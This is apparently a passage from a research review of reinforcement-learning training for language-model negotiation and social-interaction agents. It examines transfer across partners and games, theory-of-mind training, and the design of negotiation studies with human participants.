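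Liu and colleagues report the 0.408 both as the trained buyer's average reward and as its share of the surplus in completed deals, but with a deal rate of 75.0% it can't be both. Since a failed negotiation earns 0, a share of 0.408 would give an average reward of 0.31, and an average reward of 0.408 would require a share of 0.54. The trained buyer beats the gpt-5.4 buyer on either reading, but if its average reward is 0.31, its gain without penalties is about 0.28.

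SAVOIR's goal score was 10.7% lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its partner, and 17.8% lower with Gemini 3 Pro, than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Feng and colleagues suggest that training with a fixed set of partners may not prepare an agent for more capable ones, but we can't tell without knowing how the untrained model scores with the same partners. SAVOIR scored about 5.5 with Gemini 3 Pro. If the untrained model would score 4.5, training added about one point, not far from the 1.28 it added with GPT-4o (from 5.90 to 7.18), but if the untrained model would also score 5.5, training added nothing.

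An average over several new partners can also hide a gain that appears with only one of them. The sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* practised with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then faced two new buyers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A 2.3-billion-parameter seller trained at ten times the standard learning rate improved by 0.050 on average, but it scored 0.175 higher with Terra than with Sonnet. The gap for other sellers of the same size was between 0.032 and 0.079.

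If the untrained seller's gap was also in that range, the trained one gained about 0.10 to 0.12 with Terra and roughly nothing with Sonnet. The two buyers may differ in many ways besides their developer, so the result doesn't prove that familiarity with OpenAI models was the cause, but it shows why a study should report results for each partner separately. In 91.6% of this seller's turns, fragments of its formal offer also leaked into the text meant for the buyer.

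### From one game to another

Hua and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer between games. They tested the six models in SocialRL (Microsoft), each trained on one game, on all six games. Each row of the table is one model, and the last column is its average change from the untrained model on the five games it had not trained on.

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace | Average change elsewhere |
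|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 | |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | **0.656** | 0.491 | 0.282 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.150 | +0.005 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 | **0.503** | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.331 | 0.168 | +0.003 |
| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | **0.583** | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.491 | +0.050 |
| Job Interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.328 | **0.594** | 0.373 | 0.161 | +0.026 |
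| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.311 | **0.540** | 0.172 | −0.060 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.268 | **0.838** | +0.001 |

Training transferred best between the two price games. Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score by 0.317, and Marketplace training raised the Craigslist score by 0.184. No other gain between games was above 0.072.

Training on Craigslist gives the highest average in the last column, +0.050, but that gain comes entirely from Marketplace. Scores on the other four games changed by −0.019, +0.018, −0.032 and −0.035, an average of about −0.017. Training on Marketplace gives a similar result, with a large gain on Craigslist and an average change of about −0.045 on the other games.

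Job Interview is the game most likely to teach a general skill. Training on it raised the score in four of the five other games, by 0.010 to 0.072. Negotiators in Job Interview have to work out which of five issues matter most to each side, which could also help when dividing items or choosing a meeting time. The smaller gains may be noise, since scores for the same model often varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between repeated tests. Training on another game never raised the Job Interview score by more than 0.002.

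Calendar training hurt transfer the most, lowering the Craigslist score by 0.151 and the Job Interview score by 0.168. One possible cause is that the Calendar agent had learned to leave without a meeting more often, a habit that would lose deals in other games. Its deal rates in Craigslist and Job Interview would show whether this is right.

Across all 30 combinations of a training game and a different test game, 17 scores fell and 13 rose, and the average change was +0.004. Without the two price-game combinations, the average change was −0.013. Training on a game raised the score on that same game by 0.23 on average. Hua and colleagues describe the transfer as substantial and dependent on the games' structure. The dependence on structure is well supported, but transfer averaged close to zero outside the two price games.

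### What the price games share

Most of the transfer from Craigslist to Marketplace seems to have happened before reinforcement learning began. The Craigslist model first learned to imitate example negotiations, and Hua and colleagues report separate scores for a model trained only in this way. The table is based on the assumption that the fully trained Craigslist model started reinforcement learning from the same point.

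| Tested on | Untrained | After imitating Craigslist examples | After PPO on Craigslist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.397 | 0.583 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.444 | 0.491 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.375 | 0.266 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.583 | 0.586 | 0.564 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.502 | 0.494 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.456 | 0.447 |

Imitation accounts for 0.270 of the 0.317 gain on Marketplace, and PPO for only 0.047. On Craigslist, PPO contributed more than twice as much as imitation. PPO also lowered scores on the other four games, although only the Calendar drop is large. In this case, optimizing the reward mostly improved the model's play on the training game, and the model learned more broadly useful skills from imitation.

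The skill that transfers may be quite simple. A buyer that opens low, doesn't reveal its limit and concedes slowly will do better in either game than the untrained buyers, which tended to do the opposite. A short script for the $50 buyer could open at $18, in line with the trained Marketplace buyer's average, and then raise its offer in fixed steps. Running this script in both games would show how much of the gain requires understanding the seller.

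Learning a message format is a less likely explanation for the transfer between Craigslist and Marketplace because, as Hua and colleagues note, the two have different interfaces, partners and ways of setting the price range. Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo are both about dividing items, yet training on either one raised scores on the other by only about 0.015.

Training could also have made the agents firmer in general. The share of messages with language such as "firm" or "non-negotiable" rose from 3% to 23% in Craigslist and from 2% to 43% in Job Interview. The untrained models rejected offers in at most 3% of their actions, while the trained ones did so in about 14% in Deal-or-No-Deal and 20% in Job Interview. If firmness were what transferred, the Job Interview agent should have done well in the price games, but it gained only 0.010 in one and lost 0.013 in the other. Firmness may explain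 some of the losses, such as the Marketplace agent's drop of 0.108 in Job Interview, where an agent that holds out on every issue can't give up one to win another.

The larger sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, at 12 and 31 billion parameters, also gained mainly by claiming more for themselves. Between 75% and 81% of their improvement came from terms on which the two sides' interests were directly opposed, such as price. Training also changed how these sellers opened. At the higher learning rate, the 31-billion-parameter seller named contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0% before training. It would have scored 0.757 if the buyer had accepted those terms, but the final deals were worth 0.135 less.

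Buyers played by language models tend to favour the first proposal they receive, so an ambitious opening may work on many models but less well on people. Ambitious openings can't fully explain the gains, however, because the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained the most and named terms at the start in only 20.7% of negotiations. The study had no scripted seller for comparison, which is listed among its limitations.

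A designer can separate these explanations by making the agent switch roles. Suppose the $50 buyer now has to sell the $30 product. If it learned only to name low numbers, it will open near $30 and do badly. If it learned to open far from its own limit, it will start high. If it learned to judge the other side's limit from their replies, it should also stop pushing for more once the buyer is close to $50. As a further control, the designer can tell the untrained model to open low, hide its limit and concede slowly. If that instruction produces the same gain in a new game, the trained agent has probably transferred only that simple advice.

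### Training one model on all six games

A delegate that has to buy things and schedule meetings needs several of these skills in one model. Hua and colleagues trained single models on the six games in sequence, starting from a model trained to imitate Craigslist examples. They used the transfer results to choose the order. Calendar came first so that later games could repair the damage it did, and Job Interview came last because training on other games tended to erode performance on it. CaSiNo, Deal-or-No-Deal, Craigslist and Marketplace came in between. They compared this order with a random one and with one that put Job Interview first and Calendar last, against their own rules.

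| Tested on | Planned order | Random order | Order against the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| CaSiNo | 0.482 | 0.465 | 0.443 |
| Craigslist | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.497 |
| Job Interview | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.471 |
| Calendar | 0.742 | 0.541 | 0.641 |
| Marketplace | 0.803 | 0.783 | 0.698 |
| Average | 0.627 | 0.585 | 0.562 |

(Hua and colleagues give the random order's average as 0.584 in one place and 0.578 in another, but its six scores average 0.585.)

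The model trained in the planned order did about as well on average as six separate specialist models, which averaged 0.619. About four-fifths of its lead over the model trained in random order comes from one game, Calendar. Without Calendar, the planned-order model averages 0.604 and the random-order model 0.593. The reported uncertainties come from repeated tests of the finished models, not from repeated training, so another training run with the same order might give a different result.

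The scores during training only partly match the predictions. As expected, the Calendar score kept rising while the model trained on the two item-division games, from 0.621 to 0.758. But the Craigslist score was still 0.614 after the Calendar stage, although training on Calendar had sharply lowered it in the transfer tests. It then fell to 0.489 during the item-division games, which had barely lowered it in those tests. These figures are rough because they come from a small validation set, but they suggest that a transfer effect measured on an untrained model may not hold for a model that has already learned something else.

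Hua and colleagues also combined the specialists with less compute by using them as teachers for a single student model, which averaged 0.597 after 60 training steps. So someone who needs one agent for several known tasks may not need much natural transfer between them. The method doesn't help with a task that has no specialist.

### Scenes from film and television

Wang and colleagues tested SocialRL (Fudan) on AgentSense, a set of 1,225 social scenarios based on film and television scripts. Some involve more than two people, and some require the agent to infer private information. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often the agent achieved its goal, averaged over four partners. The last column shows the gain with the same partners on SOTOPIA-π, the source of the training scenarios.

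| Base model | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Gain on SOTOPIA-π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% | 66.7% | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3% | 80.5% | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 86.0% | 87.2% | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.3% | 68.1% | 21.8 | 21.8 |

The average gain was 9.6 points on AgentSense, compared with 10.7 on SOTOPIA-π, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. LLaMA gained little, but it started at 86.0%, not far below GPT-5.5's 91.7%. Reinforcement learning also kept its advantage over imitation. With Qwen2.5-7B, imitation reached 61.8% on AgentSense, 4.9 points below SocialRL (Fudan), the same gap as on SOTOPIA-π.

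These results look much better than the transfer between Microsoft's games, probably because the two Fudan benchmarks are more alike. In both, a character with a private goal talks to others in text, and a language model decides whether the character succeeded. The benchmarks differ mainly in their stories, whereas Craigslist and Calendar differ in what counts as a good result. The improvement could also come from the similar judging, because an agent that has learned to state every agreement explicitly gives a judge clearer evidence of success in any scenario, even if it achieves no more than before.

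The improvement in relationships was also smaller than the paper's text suggests. Wang and colleagues write that Qwen3-8B's relationship score on AgentSense rose by 0.293, to 0.444. But in their results the untrained model scored 0.392, so the gain was 0.052. They probably subtracted the model's untrained score on SOTOPIA-π, 0.151, by mistake.

### Understanding what others think and predicting what they do

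If training taught agents to understand other people, they should do better on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Hua and colleagues examined two parts of this ability in four of their games: inferring the partner's private preferences and predicting the partner's reply to the agent's next move.

Telling the untrained model to write out both before acting lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353. Hua and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 produce example negotiations that included this reasoning, and trained the small model to imitate them. The model scored 0.546, compared with 0.500 for a model that imitated only the actions. Over half of that advantage came from Craigslist. When they trained one model on all four games together, it scored 0.525 with the reasoning and 0.495 without it. None of these models was trained with reinforcement learning.

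The trained models that predicted their partner's next action more accurately also negotiated better, but accuracy at inferring preferences had little relationship with success. This makes sense because the $50 buyer may correctly infer that the seller wants a quick sale and still not know whether the seller will accept $35.

However, the comparison favors next-action prediction because training improved it more. Its accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points, from about 54%, while accuracy on preferences rose only from 62% to between 63% and 71%, too small a change to track success closely. Better prediction may also be a sign that a model learned more from GPT-5.2 overall. Showing that it causes better results would require improving the predictions without changing the rest of the training.

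Tests of theory of mind as a separate skill are less encouraging. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to answer questions about what characters in stories and conversations believe. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. They took 900 training examples from each of three datasets and trained a separate model on each combination of datasets. The table compares these models with the untrained model reasoning step by step.

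| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM, two-choice questions | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| HiToM | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| OpenToM, not used in training | 59.2% | 56.9% to 61.8% |
| FANToM, questions answered with a list | 43.0% | 40.9% to 45.9% |

Each of the first three rows shows a model trained only on that row's dataset, and the last two show the range over all seven trained models. Accuracy rose by 28 to 65 points on the datasets used in training and hardly changed on OpenToM. The last row is the most informative because the list questions use the same conversations as the two-choice questions but ask for all the characters who know some fact. A model that had learned to keep track of who knows what should have improved on both. The untrained model did worse than guessing on the two-choice questions, so part of the jump to 91.5% may come from correcting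 one consistent mistake.

Good results on unseen questions can be misleading, as on the HiToM benchmark. A first-order question asks what Anna believes, a second-order question asks what Ben thinks Anna believes, and so on. Sarangi and Salam trained a model on the first three orders. It scored 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on those orders and 94.2% on the fourth, which it had never seen, although higher orders are generally harder for both people and the untrained model. All HiToM stories come from templates, and Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model found a pattern in them that is easier to use in more complicated questions. Training a model only on fourth-order questions lowered its score on the simplest ones from 65.8% to 35.0%.

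This study used one 7-billion-parameter model and rewarded only the final answer, so larger models or more varied training might do better. Its results don't conflict with those of Hua and colleagues, who trained on full reasoning and tested in the same games. Together, the two studies suggest that a small model can learn to predict a partner in a game it has practised without gaining a general understanding of other minds.

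### Can games improve reasoning in general?

Other researchers have tested whether training on games improves reasoning outside them. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models by self-play on simple zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and found that the models' reasoning improved without human supervision. *MARSHAL* (2025) uses self-play in strategic games to improve reasoning in systems of several agents. Sarangi and Salam, who found no transfer in social reasoning, contrast their result with earlier work in which training on logic puzzles improved performance in mathematics.

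These results make social skill harder to distinguish from general reasoning. If playing games improves a model's reasoning overall, the model may negotiate better in a new game without having learned anything about people. A useful comparison would be a second model trained for just as long on mathematics or single-player puzzles. If both models improved equally at a new negotiation, the improvement should be attributed to general reasoning.

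### Negotiating with people

Liu et al. and Hua et al. report results from negotiations with other models. Older agents had mixed results with people. Reward training made Lewis et al.'s agent do worse, while Liao et al.'s agents improved, mostly by completing more games.

*PieArena* (2026) shows that a larger test of bargaining with people is practical. In one exercise, students in a negotiation course played sellers and language-model agents played buyers. Each student faced either a basic or a more elaborate version of the agent, and who spoke first varied at random. Of the 89 complete sessions, 92.1% ended in a deal. In a later assignment about hiring, the students negotiated with the elaborate version after lessons on trading one issue against another. These agents relied on added instructions and software around the model, so negotiating with them doesn't test whether reward training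 carries over to people.

A study of that size would be large enough to test the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained. Suppose half of 90 human sellers negotiated with the trained buyer and half with another buyer, and the standard deviation of rewards across negotiations was 0.3. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18. With gpt-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned 0.68 more reward than the untrained buyer and 0.23 more than the gpt-5.4 buyer, so the study would probably detect a difference of either size with human sellers.

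In a test with people, the deal rate would matter as much as the price. With gpt-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer failed to reach a deal in 25% of negotiations, while the gpt-5.4 buyer failed in about 9%. The trained buyer still did better overall because it got much better prices. People might walk away more often than gpt-5.4 did, as they did from the reward-trained agent of 2017.
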